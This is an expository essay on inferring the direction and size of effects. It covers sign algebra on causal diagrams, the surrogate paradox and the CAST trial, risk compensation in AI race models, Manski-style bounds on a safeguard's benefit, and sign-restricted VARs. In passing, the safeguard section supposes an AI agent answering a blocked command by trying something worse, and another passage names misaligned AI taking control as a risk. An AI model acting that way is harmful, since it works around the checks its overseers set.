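These comparisons cover only benefits, so they settle a choice only if the better package costs no more than the other. They also require a ranking that holds in every possible state, and the funder doesn't have one because either B or C could have the larger effect.

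## What happens to a known direction along a chain of causes?

People usually infer the direction of a measure's effect from a chain of smaller steps. To reduce accidents, for instance, shared incident reporting has to help engineers find flaws, and finding more flaws has to lead to fewer accidents. Even when the direction of each step is well supported, the measure as a whole can have the opposite effect to the one people inferred.

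### Multiplying and adding signs

Wellman worked out rules for such chains in the same paper as his test-or-treat problem. His diagrams have an arrow from each cause to its effect, marked with a plus, a minus, a zero for no effect, or a question mark for an unknown direction. A plus on the arrow from *a* to *b* means that *b* is at least as likely when *a* is true as when *a* is false, for every combination of the other factors.

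Along a chain, signs multiply in the same way as positive and negative numbers.

| Multiply | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

Suppose audits help a company find flaws (plus), and finding flaws makes an accident less likely (minus). Multiplying the two signs gives a minus, so audits make an accident less likely.

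If a measure affects the same outcome by two separate paths, the signs of the paths add.

| Add | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

If audits also take engineers away from monitoring, which makes an accident more likely, this increase opposes the reduction from the other path, and the direction of the total effect is unknown. Adding any effect to one whose direction is unknown gives a total whose direction is also unknown, so a few conflicts in a large diagram can leave hardly any directions known.

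The rule for two positive links has a short proof. Take a chain from *a* to *b* to *c*, with no other path from *a* to *c*, and hold all other factors fixed. Let *p*₁ be the probability of *b* when *a* is true and *p*₀ its probability when *a* is false. Let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the probabilities of *c* when *b* is true and false. Then

probability of *c* with *a* = *p*₁*q*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*q*₀ = *q*₀ + *p*₁(*q*₁ − *q*₀),

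probability of *c* without *a* = *q*₀ + *p*₀(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The difference is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*q*₁ − *q*₀). Neither bracket is negative, because both links are positive, so *a* can't make *c* less likely. This is true whatever values the other factors take.

The formula also shows how effects shrink along a chain. If an audit raises the chance of finding a flaw from 40% to 70%, and finding it lowers the chance of an accident from 50% to 30%, the audit lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. After several more links, an effect may be too small to matter even if its direction is certain.

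### When the links hold only on average

The proof needs each link to keep its direction whatever the other factors are. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) uses this as a condition for putting signs on causal diagrams. An arrow gets a plus sign if increasing the cause never lowers the effect in any single case, with the other direct causes held fixed. This is monotone response, which data alone can't confirm.

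They therefore also allow a weaker condition, essentially Wellman's. Increasing the cause must never reduce the chance that the effect exceeds any given level, whatever values the other direct causes take. The effect may still fall in individual cases. Researchers can check this condition if they have data on every variable in the diagram. If all paths from a measure to an outcome are positive in this sense, the measure doesn't lower the outcome on average, once the analysis accounts for common causes. An arrow that fails the condition has no sign, and neither does any path that includes it.

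A link that is positive only on average can fail the condition. In an invented example, a developer applies a new training method to ten AI systems and tracks a safety score. Eight are chatbots that can do no harm whatever their score. The other two are agents that control bank accounts, and each point on their score prevents 1 unit of harm.

| | Each chatbot | Each agent | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
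| Change in score from the training | +10 | −10 | +6 |
| Harm prevented per extra point | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harm prevented by the training | 0 | −10 | −2 |

The training causes an average of 2 units of harm per system, even though it raises the average score and a higher score prevents harm on average. Multiplying the two average effects wrongly suggests that the training prevents 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 units. The difference of 3.2 comes from the covariance between the two effects, which is negative because the training lowers the score in agents, the only systems where the score affects harm. Separate diagrams for chatbots and agents would have given the right direction for each, with no change in harm for chatbots and more harm for agents.

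### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a proxy a "surrogate". The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that this can happen even when improving the proxy causes a better outcome on average, as in the example of the ten systems.

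The paradox can arise when averages hide who is affected. It can also arise when the treatment affects the outcome without going through the proxy. For example, a training method might raise a model's safety score but also make the model better at writing malware, which the score doesn't cover.

The remaining source is a common cause of the proxy and the outcome. For example, careful staff may give a company both high safety scores and few accidents. A careless company that trains its model to score well would then raise its score without reducing accidents. This training would be useless but harmless if the score itself had no effect on accidents. But the common cause can also hide harm done by the score, for example if customers trust a high-scoring model with more dangerous work.

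A trial of heart drugs shows how serious the paradox can be. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and in 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing them also prevented deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, gives the main results. The trial enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Encainide or flecainide was given to 755 of them, and a placebo to the other 743. The researchers stopped the comparison early, after an average of ten months of follow-up. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a heart-rhythm disturbance (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5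 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about equally common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. This suggests a direct path, in which the drugs made such episodes harder to survive. The researchers then tested another drug, ethmozine, and stopped that trial too, in 1992, because more patients died on the drug.

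*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial, of the drug lorcainide, with a similar pattern. After six weeks, severe rhythm disturbances affected 8% of the patients examined on lorcainide and 38% of those on a placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who had started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on the placebo. The researchers still called lorcainide "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", though they added that the study was not designed to evaluate survival. Even the 8% is doubtful, because only 24 patients on the drug and 34 on the placebo were available for that examination. If the patients with the worst heart rhythms died first, their deaths would have made the drug look better.

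The harm found in CAST doesn't necessarily carry over to other patients either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's results too readily to kinds of heart disease it did not cover.

### Questions to ask about a proxy

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a proxy is safe to use. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the proxy? Might a common cause explain why the proxy and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment change the proxy in one group of people while the proxy affects the outcome in a different group? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the proxy deserves more confidence, although answering them takes judgement.

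Asking about other causal paths would have raised a warning about flecainide. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease, which is why researchers set up CAST.

An AI benchmark might measure how often a model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks. Training that raises the refusal rate might also teach the model more about attacks. Companies whose models refuse more often may have few incidents because they also screen their customers. And the training may mainly affect crude requests from people who couldn't have carried out an attack anyway, while skilled attackers get around it. A developer would need evidence against all three possibilities before treating a higher refusal rate as proof of less cybercrime, though none of them shows that the training does harm.

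### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* distinguishes two properties of an intervention, which is useful for planning. An intervention usually targets some variable, such as the number of stolen models. It has outcome robustness if moving that variable in the chosen direction would make things better overall. It has implementation robustness if it moves the variable in that direction without moving others in ways that could outweigh the benefit.

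DiGiovanni gives an example of each failure. The goal of having humans, rather than misaligned AI, settle space lacks outcome robustness because each of these futures could take so many forms that it is unclear which would be better. Work on AI safety could lack implementation robustness if it makes AI companies complacent and so increases the risk of AI taking control from people. It could also reduce that risk but increase another, such as a war between great powers with new weapons.

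For measure B in the funder's example, which protects model weights from theft, outcome robustness means that fewer thefts would lead to less harm. That seems likely, though some stolen models might end up with people who use them harmlessly. Implementation robustness is harder to establish. Better security has to prevent thefts, not just make them harder, without shutting out researchers who would have found dangerous flaws or making the company so confident that it builds more dangerous models. The funder assumed all of this when it assumed that B does no damage.

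In Wellman's diagrams, outcome robustness depends on the arrow from the target variable to the final outcome. Implementation robustness depends on the arrow from the measure to the target variable, and on every path that bypasses the target variable. DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check one kind of robustness and overlook the other. For example, an engineer may know from thorough testing that a lock works, but not have considered what the company will do once it trusts the lock.

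### When safer systems lead to more use

Suppose a measure reduces accidents per AI system by 20%, and companies respond by deploying 30% more systems. Total accidents are then

0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

times what they were before, an increase of 4%. The break-even growth in deployment is 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

If accidents per system fall by a share *p*, total accidents stay the same when the number of systems grows by *p*/(1 − *p*). This break-even growth is 100% for a 50% reduction and 900% for a 90% reduction, so growth in use can cancel a small safety improvement much more easily than a large one. Even if total accidents rise, the overall result may not be worse, because the extra systems may do enough good to justify the extra accidents.

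Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. People take more risk when an activity becomes safer, as when drivers go faster because they are wearing seatbelts. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* notes that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology but doesn't eliminate it. The group expects more risk compensation in AI, partly because companies can use a safety improvement to build riskier systems and get ahead of their rivals.

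*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme argument that does not depend on rivals. It compares AI to a climber who is sure to fall eventually. Safety equipment lets her climb higher, so when she falls, she dies instead of breaking a few bones. If AI is sure to fail eventually, and a failure is worse the more powerful the AI is, then a measure that merely delays the failure makes it worse. The argument depends on failure being inevitable, so a measure that might prevent the failure altogether, or that gives people time to learn how to prevent it, could still be worthwhile.

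### Models of races

In a race between AI developers, a safety improvement can change how much risk each developer is willing to take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a powerful technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits may eventually learn to deploy the technology without risk, but its rival may win in the meantime.

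A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher enmity makes losing worse, so the states accept more risk.

In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each deployment of a state's most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and they deploy the weaker version only if they draw level before either has mastered the technology. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately. In this example, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% when a full deployment carries a 21% risk, but about 17% when it carries a 16% risk. The safer technology makes disaster about four times as likely because both states deploy it immediately instead of waiting.

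Reducing the risk further below 17% does help, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions and can't become more reckless. But even at 5%, the lowest risk the example allows, the overall chance of disaster is about 5%, slightly more than when both states waited. The comparison also assumes that the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour available, which real rivals may not do.

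Whether a safety improvement raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how the rivals behave before it. If they are so hostile that they would deploy the riskiest version anyway, the improvement lowers the risk. If they are holding back because the technology is dangerous, a modest improvement can raise the risk by tempting them to use it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

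Modeling Cooperation describes a related model by Trager and other researchers, in which developers choose how much safety to give up for performance. Developers far from the limits of what they can build may offset an entire safety improvement by building more capable systems. Those at the limit can't, so they become safer. In this model, an improvement can raise total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers these assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A partial loss of the benefit seems more plausible than a reversal, but a decision maker who knows only the direction of the technical improvement can't tell how much of the benefit will remain.

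Two newer models are about when firms stop or slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. More advanced technology earns more but is more dangerous to develop, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops its technology beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further development equals the danger.

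In one of their examples, the danger at technology level *t* is *λ*₀e^(*κt*), so it starts at *λ*₀ and grows at a rate *κ*. If *G* is the gain from further development when the firms are level, the furthest they will go is

*T* = (1/*κ*) × ln(*G*/*λ*₀).

Adding up the danger from the start to *T* gives (*G* − *λ*₀)/*κ*, so the chance of a disaster along the way is 1 − e^(−(*G* − *λ*₀)/*κ*). Some of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values give *G* = 0.8 and *κ* = 0.4. With *λ*₀ = 0.2, the firms go no further than 3.5, and the chance of disaster by that point is 78%. Halving the danger at every level, so that *λ*₀ = 0.1, moves the limit to 5.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 83%, because the firms stop at the same level of danger but take longer to reach it. They also earn profits for longer, so the higher chance of disaster doesn't show that everyone is worse off.

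The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and restart, and adds safety research that advances at a steady speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm is ahead of this research. Two firms can therefore avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does. Whether they have an incentive to pace depends on *λ*, the danger of being ahead of safety research, and *g*, the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed.

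If the danger is constant, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*, then:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A measure that cuts the danger of being ahead of safety research from 1.2 to 0.4 would move the firms from pacing, which carries no risk, to a race that eventually ends in disaster. But if safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace even with a danger of 0.4. They gain little by racing because they can already advance at 90% of their top speed without risk. In this model, "making AI safer" can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether it reduces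 the danger of being ahead or speeds up safety research.

Narrowing the gap between competitors can also either increase or reduce danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that if safety greatly reduces performance, described there as the more likely case, subsidies that bring developers' capabilities closer together lead developers to cut corners on safety. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is similarly dangerous when enmity is moderate or the trailing state has little chance of winning. But a close race is safer when enmity is high and the trailing state could win by gambling, because a state that catches up has less reason to gamble.

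All these models assume that competitors weigh the risks consistently, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether participants in a simplified race responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitudes to risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. If real developers respond the same way, making the technology safer might increase their risk-taking less than the models predict, while a measure that slows only some developers could make those developers more reckless.

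## How do assumptions about direction become numerical bounds?

An analyst can also use a credible assumption about direction to put bounds on the size of an effect, by combining it with data on how often harm occurs. Manski introduced the basic method in 1990 for treatments whose results researchers can observe only in the people who receive them. It works the same way for AI safeguards, as an invented example shows.

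Suppose 40% of deployed AI systems use a certain safeguard, and 5% of these have an incident in a year. Of the 60% without the safeguard, 10% have an incident. A regulator wants to know how much lower the incident rate would be if every system used the safeguard than if none did. Subtracting the two rates gives 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points, which is right only if the companies that use the safeguard are otherwise like those that don't.

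### Bounds without assumptions

If every deployment used the safeguard, the incident rate would be between 2% and 62%. The 40% of deployments that already use it have a 5% incident rate, so they contribute 2 percentage points to the overall rate. Nobody knows how many of the other 60% would have had an incident with the safeguard. It could be none or all of them, so they add between 0 and 60 percentage points.

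If no one used the safeguard, the 60% of deployments that already go without it would contribute 6 percentage points to the overall rate, because their own rate is 10%. The other 40% would add between 0 and 40 points, so the overall rate would be between 6% and 46%.

The reduction is the rate with no use minus the rate with universal use. It could be anywhere from 6 − 62 = −56 points to 46 − 2 = 44 points, so the safeguard might make things much worse or much better.

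Without data, the reduction could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so the data have halved the range. When an outcome either happens or doesn't, the range is always 100 points wide, because each deployment shows the outcome under only one policy. The range also always includes zero, because the same records could arise even if the safeguard never changed an outcome. An analyst therefore has to assume something to learn even the direction of the effect from such records.

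The range itself depends on two conditions. The records must be accurate, which they won't be if companies hide incidents, and one company's safeguard must not affect another company's incidents. If attackers switch from protected systems to unprotected ones, some incidents in the unprotected group happen because other companies have the safeguard. The 10% rate would then be a poor estimate of the rate if no company used the safeguard.

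### If the safeguard never causes an incident

Now assume monotone response, meaning that the safeguard never causes an incident in a deployment that would otherwise have avoided one. The non-users that had no incident during the year would then also have had none with the safeguard. At most 10% of non-users would therefore have had an incident if they had used it, so the rate under universal use is between 2% and 2% + 6% = 8%.

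Under the same assumption, the 5% of users that had an incident would also have had one without the safeguard, so the rate with no use is at least 6 + 2 = 8%. It could be as high as 46%. The reduction is therefore between 8 − 8 = 0 and 46 − 2 = 44 percentage points.

This assumption removes the negative values but leaves the upper limit unchanged. The data still allow for a safeguard so effective that all its users would have had an incident without it. The funder's ranges for measures B and C start at zero because of the same kind of assumption, and their upper limits need other support.

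Monotone response is false if the safeguard harms even one deployment, for example because an AI agent reacts to a blocked command by trying something worse. But the analysis is still useful if there are only a few such exceptions. If universal use would cause new incidents in at most 1% of deployments, the lower limit falls from 0 to −1, still far from −56.

### If safer companies adopt it

Another assumption is about who uses the safeguard. Careful companies may be more likely to install it and less likely to have incidents with or without it. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call this kind of assumption monotone treatment selection. Here it means that users' average incident rate would be no higher than non-users' if both groups had the safeguard, and also if neither did.

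Manski and Pepper distinguish monotone selection from monotone response, which is easily confused with it. Monotone response compares the same deployment with and without the safeguard. Monotone selection compares different deployments under the same policy, and it could hold even if the safeguard does harm.

The assumption limits each unknown rate. Without the safeguard, users would have had an incident rate of at most 10%, the rate among non-users, so the overall rate with no use is between 6% and 6 + 4 = 10%. With the safeguard, non-users would have had a rate of at least 5%, the rate among users, so the overall rate under universal use is between 2 + 3 = 5% and 62%. Going from no use to universal use would therefore reduce the rate by between 6 − 62 = −56 and 10 − 5 = 5 points.

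Monotone selection lowers the upper limit on the reduction to 5 points but does not rule out harm. Adding monotone response rules it out. Each unknown rate must then lie between 5% and 10%, which gives a rate of 5% to 8% under universal use and 8% to 10% under no use. The reduction is therefore between 0 and 5 points.

| Assumptions | Incident rate with universal use | Incident rate with no use | Reduction in points |
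|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% to 62% | 6% to 46% | −56 to 44 |
| The safeguard never causes an incident | 2% to 8% | 8% to 46% | 0 to 44 |
| Safer companies adopt it | 5% to 62% | 6% to 10% | −56 to 5 |
| It never causes an incident, and safer companies adopt it | 5% to 8% | 8% to 10% | 0 to 5 |
| Riskier companies adopt it | 2% to 5% | 10% to 46% | 5 to 44 |
| Users and non-users are alike on average | 5% | 10% | 5 |

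In the row for riskier companies, the companies that adopt the safeguard are those more prone to incidents, perhaps because their agents control bank accounts or because a law requires the safeguard for dangerous uses. Users would then have had an incident rate of at least 10% without it, and non-users would have had a rate of at most 5% with it. The safeguard therefore reduces the rate by at least 5 percentage points, even if it sometimes causes incidents. The simple difference between the two groups' rates is the largest possible benefit if safer companies adopt the safeguard, and the smallest possible benefit if riskier ones do.

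Incident records from before the safeguard existed could help to decide between these assumptions. If the companies that later adopted it had fewer incidents than the others, that supports the assumption that adopters are safer companies, at least when no company has the safeguard.

The data can also contradict the assumptions. Suppose that 12% of users had an incident, compared with 10% of non-users. Monotone response implies that the users' rate without the safeguard would have been at least 12%, but monotone selection implies that it would have been at most 10%. At least one of the assumptions must then be false, though data that fit both wouldn't prove either.

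Using both assumptions matters even more when harm has no known maximum. The calculation without assumptions relied on the fact that a group's incident rate can't exceed 100%, but financial losses have no such ceiling. Suppose that users lose $50,000 a year on average and non-users lose $100,000. Monotone response alone gives a saving of at least zero, with no upper limit. Monotone selection alone gives a saving of at most $50,000, with no limit on how much the safeguard might increase losses. Together they give a saving of between $0 and $50,000 per deployment.

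Manski and Pepper (1998) used such assumptions with real data to bound how much education raises wages, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*. Monotone response here means that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage. Monotone selection means that people who stay in school longer would earn at least as much on average as people who leave earlier, if both groups had the same schooling. They also assumed that people with higher scores on an aptitude test would earn at least as much on average at any given level of schooling. The test score assumption barely narrowed the bounds by itself, but all three together gave fairly tight bounds.

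### Comparing several groups

The test score is an example of what Manski and Pepper call a monotone instrumental variable, which gives the order of groups but not the distance between them. Manski shows how comparing groups narrows a range with a medical example in which three doctors treat different patients. Without assumptions, the data put the chance of survival under a given treatment at 40% to 70% for the first doctor's patients, 20% to 60% for the second's, and 50% to 100% for the third's. If the three groups would do equally well on the treatment, the true chance has to lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%, and neither limit comes from the narrowest range.

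A weaker assumption than equal chances is that the second doctor's patients would do at least as well as the first's, and the third's at least as well as the second's. A lower limit for one doctor's patients then also applies to the patients of every later doctor, and an upper limit to the patients of every earlier doctor.

| Assumption | First doctor's patients | Second doctor's patients | Third doctor's patients | Average, if the groups are the same size |
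|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% to 70% | 20% to 60% | 50% to 100% | 37% to 77% |
| Survival never falls from one group to the next | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 50% to 100% | 43% to 73% |
| Survival is equal | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% |

An analyst of AI incidents might order companies in the same way, by the size of their security teams. The ordering narrows the ranges found without assumptions only if the lower or upper limit falls from one group to the next, as it does between the first two doctors here.

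The method takes the highest of several lower limits, and with small samples the highest estimate is often too high by chance. The lowest upper limit tends to be too low for the same reason. Manski and Pepper therefore warn that the estimated range is usually narrower than the true one, and they describe a correction.

### The law of decreasing credibility

The incident example illustrates Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, by which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The range from 0 to 5 requires two assumptions, that the safeguard never causes an incident and that safer companies adopt it, so it can't be more credible than a range that requires only one of them. The law can't be used to rank the two assumptions against each other, because their credibility depends on what people know about the safeguard and the companies.

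It also leaves open what "credible" means. Manski found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible", and he offers no general definition himself.

People usually complain that wide ranges are unusable. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a cautious analysis of this kind for surveys in 1954, but later played it down because the possible errors were too large to be useful. Election polls can have the same problem. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, fewer than 1.4% of people responded to a US poll in May 2024, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

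That range is too wide to plan a campaign on, but it shows that the 54.4% figure comes almost entirely from an assumption about people who didn't answer. Manski also thinks that researchers with different beliefs can agree on weak assumptions, then argue about each further assumption separately.

One such assumption is that two groups differ by no more than some stated amount, which economists call bounded variation. In the incident example, suppose that users and non-users would differ by at most *d* points if both had the safeguard, and by at most *d* points if neither did. The rate under universal use is then 5 ± 0.6*d*, and the rate with no use is 10 ± 0.4*d*. The reduction is

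5 ± *d* points.

If *d* is 3, the safeguard reduces incidents by between 2 and 8 points. We can conclude that it reduces them only if *d* is less than 5 or some other assumption rules out harm. Analysts who disagree about the safeguard can debate whether companies that use it differ from the others by as much as 5 points, which may be easier to settle.

Better data can ease the trade-off. Manski gives randomised experiments as the main example. If the safeguard is assigned to deployments at random and every company complies, users and non-users differ only by chance, so the effect in those deployments is 5 points, apart from sampling error. Outside an experiment, the assumption that users and non-users are alike lacks this support.

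Knowing the direction of an effect can also help with measures that nobody has tried in quite the proposed form. In *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, Higbee (2023) used data on four prices for an electricity connection in rural Kenya to bound demand at prices not offered in the experiment. He assumed, among other things, that demand never rises with price.

### Would a superintelligent analyst do better?

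Jeff Dominitz and Manski ask in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* whether AI could overcome these limits. More records of the same kind would still show each deployment under only one policy, so an analyst needs either a different type of data or an assumption to fill the gaps.

In the incident example, the same records could arise whether universal use of the safeguard raises the incident rate by 56 percentage points or lowers it by 44. No analyst, however intelligent, could tell from those records alone which is true.

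A superintelligent analyst could still design a better experiment, or know enough about why companies adopt safeguards to defend a stronger assumption. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI based on current machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions, but they don't rule out that some future kind of AI will be. Their doubt is a prediction about technology and is much less certain than the argument about missing records.

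Part of Dominitz and Manski's reason is how machine learning researchers now handle missing data. In the published work they looked at, researchers mostly filled gaps with artificial values, assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Dominitz and Manski found no work that used weaker assumptions to get a range. An AI system that followed the same practice with the incident data would report a reduction of 5 points and might not mention that the figure depends on who adopts.

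### When several things move together

The incident data compare many deployments in the same year. Sometimes an analyst instead has only a few series that rise and fall together, such as monthly spending on monitoring and monthly incidents. Monitoring may reduce incidents, but a rise in incidents may also make companies spend more on monitoring. Economists have the same problem with interest rates, prices and output, because central banks react to the economy they are trying to influence.

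One approach, called a sign restriction, is to assume the direction in which some of the series respond to a particular cause. Uhlig (2005) used sign restrictions in *What are the effects of monetary policy on output?* to study what happens when a central bank unexpectedly tightens policy.

1. Estimate how the series move together. A statistical model called a vector autoregression predicts each series from the past values of all of them. What it fails to predict is the month's surprise in each series, and the surprises are usually correlated.
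2. Generate possible explanations of the surprises. Each explanation treats them as the combined result of separate, independent causes.
3. Use the model to work out how every series would respond to the cause of interest over the following months.
4. Keep the explanations in which the responses have the assumed signs, and throw out the rest.
5. Report the responses in the explanations that remain.

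The second step is possible because different sets of causes can produce the same correlations. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the surprises, any matrix *A* with *AA*′ = Σ describes a set of independent causes that would produce it. Each column of *A* lists the immediate effects of one cause. With *m* series there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 free choices in *A*, or one for two series and 15 for six. There are infinitely many possible matrices, so Uhlig's program draws them at random. He looked for only the monetary policy column and left the other causes unexplained.

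### A case with two series

This example about monitoring and incidents again uses invented figures and covers only immediate effects. The surprises in monitoring and incidents, each measured in its own standard deviations, have a correlation of −0.6. The surprises have two independent causes. A "safety push", perhaps from a new law, raises monitoring and lowers incidents. A "new danger", such as a new method of attack, raises incidents and makes companies monitor more.

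We can write the surprises as

monitoring = cos *p* × push + sin *p* × danger,

incidents = −cos *q* × push + sin *q* × danger.

The correlation between them is −cos *p* cos *q* + sin *p* sin *q*, which equals −cos(*p* + *q*). For this to be −0.6, *p* and *q* must add up to about 53.1°. The four effects have the assumed signs when neither angle is negative, so every acceptable explanation is a way of dividing about 53.1° between *p* and *q*.

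| *p* | Push: effect on monitoring | Push: effect on incidents | Danger: effect on monitoring | Danger: effect on incidents | Fall in incidents per unit of extra monitoring | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16.3° | 0.96 | −0.35 | −0.28 | 0.94 | 0.37 | No |
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 26.6° | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 53.1° | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.67 | Yes |

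All four rows fit the data equally well. The program rejects the top one because it implies that companies monitor less when a new danger appears. In the remaining explanations, a push that raises monitoring by one unit lowers incidents by 0.6 to 1.67 units. The assumptions were only about direction, but combined with the correlation they give both a lower and an upper bound on the effect.

This doesn't always work. If the correlation were +0.6, the two angles would have to add up to 126.9°, and the fall in incidents per unit of monitoring could be anything from zero upwards. The analyst would learn nothing about the size of this fall beyond the initial assumption that a push lowers incidents.

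The range can also be wrong if the list of causes is incomplete. For example, more careful staff might both increase monitoring and reduce incidents. If the list omits this common cause, the program will attribute its effects to a safety push, even if monitoring itself is useless.

### What Uhlig found

Uhlig worried that research on monetary policy was circular. Economists expected a rise in interest rates to reduce output, and they tended to distrust methods that gave a different answer. He therefore made no assumption about how output would respond. He assumed instead that, for six months after an unexpected tightening, prices and a measure of banks' reserves would not rise and the central bank's interest rate would not fall.

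Uhlig applied the method to six monthly series for the United States from 1965 to 2003. The effect on output was unclear. With a probability of two thirds, a typical monetary tightening changed output by no more than 0.2% in either direction at any point in the next five years. A standard method applied to the same data gave the textbook result, a fall in output. When Uhlig required the signs to hold for one or two years instead of six months, his results moved towards a rise in output.

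Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez (2015), in *The Systematic Component of Monetary Policy in SVARs*, also left the response of output open but reached the conventional conclusion that an unexpected tightening reduces output. They restricted how the central bank sets policy in response to the economy, rather than what happens after a surprise. Two sets of fairly mild assumptions therefore led to different views of the same question, which an analyst who tried only one set would have missed.

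### Hidden assumptions and mixed causes

A probability such as Uhlig's two thirds depends partly on how the program draws explanations. In the monitoring example, suppose it draws *p* evenly between 0° and 53.1°. Half of the draws then put the fall in incidents between 0.6 and 1 per unit of monitoring, although that is only three eighths of the full range of 0.6 to 1.67. The middle two thirds of the draws run from about 0.72 to 1.38. An analyst might report this as the likely range, but the data fit 1 no better than 0.6 or 1.67. A different way of drawing *p* would give a different likely range, and collecting more data would not remove this dependence.

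*Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (Baumeister and Hamilton, 2015) makes this criticism in general form. The random draws amount to a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data about which explanations are likely. Among the explanations that fit, the data can't override it. Uhlig acknowledged that he treated all acceptable explanations as equally likely and that other priors would probably change the results, though he suspected not by much. Baumeister and Hamilton want researchers to choose a prior deliberately and defend it, for instance with evidence from earlier studies. Their *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes* (2020) returns to the problem and criticises how economists typically report such results.

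In 2021, the economists Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa proposed instead reporting the range of answers across all the priors that fit the restrictions. In the monitoring example, that means reporting 0.6 to 1.67 and leaving out the "likely" middle. The result is less impressive but doesn't depend on how a program draws angles. It suits a funder who has no credible probabilities and will need a rule for choosing between overlapping ranges anyway.

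Reporting the full range doesn't help when causes that would fail the test separately pass it together. Uhlig acknowledged that a combination of other events could look like a change in monetary policy. Suppose, in invented units, that good harvests lower prices by 2, raise output by 1 and lower interest rates by 1. A burst of consumer spending raises prices by 1, output by 1 and interest rates by 2. If both happen in the same month, prices fall by 1, output rises by 2 and interest rates rise by 1. Prices and interest rates have moved as the test requires for a tightening, so if reserves don't rise, the program keeps the mixture and records that tight money raises output. The economist Christian Wolf argued in 2020 that such mixtures explain results like Uhlig's, and that restrictions on how the central bank reacts, like those Arias and colleagues use, work better against them.

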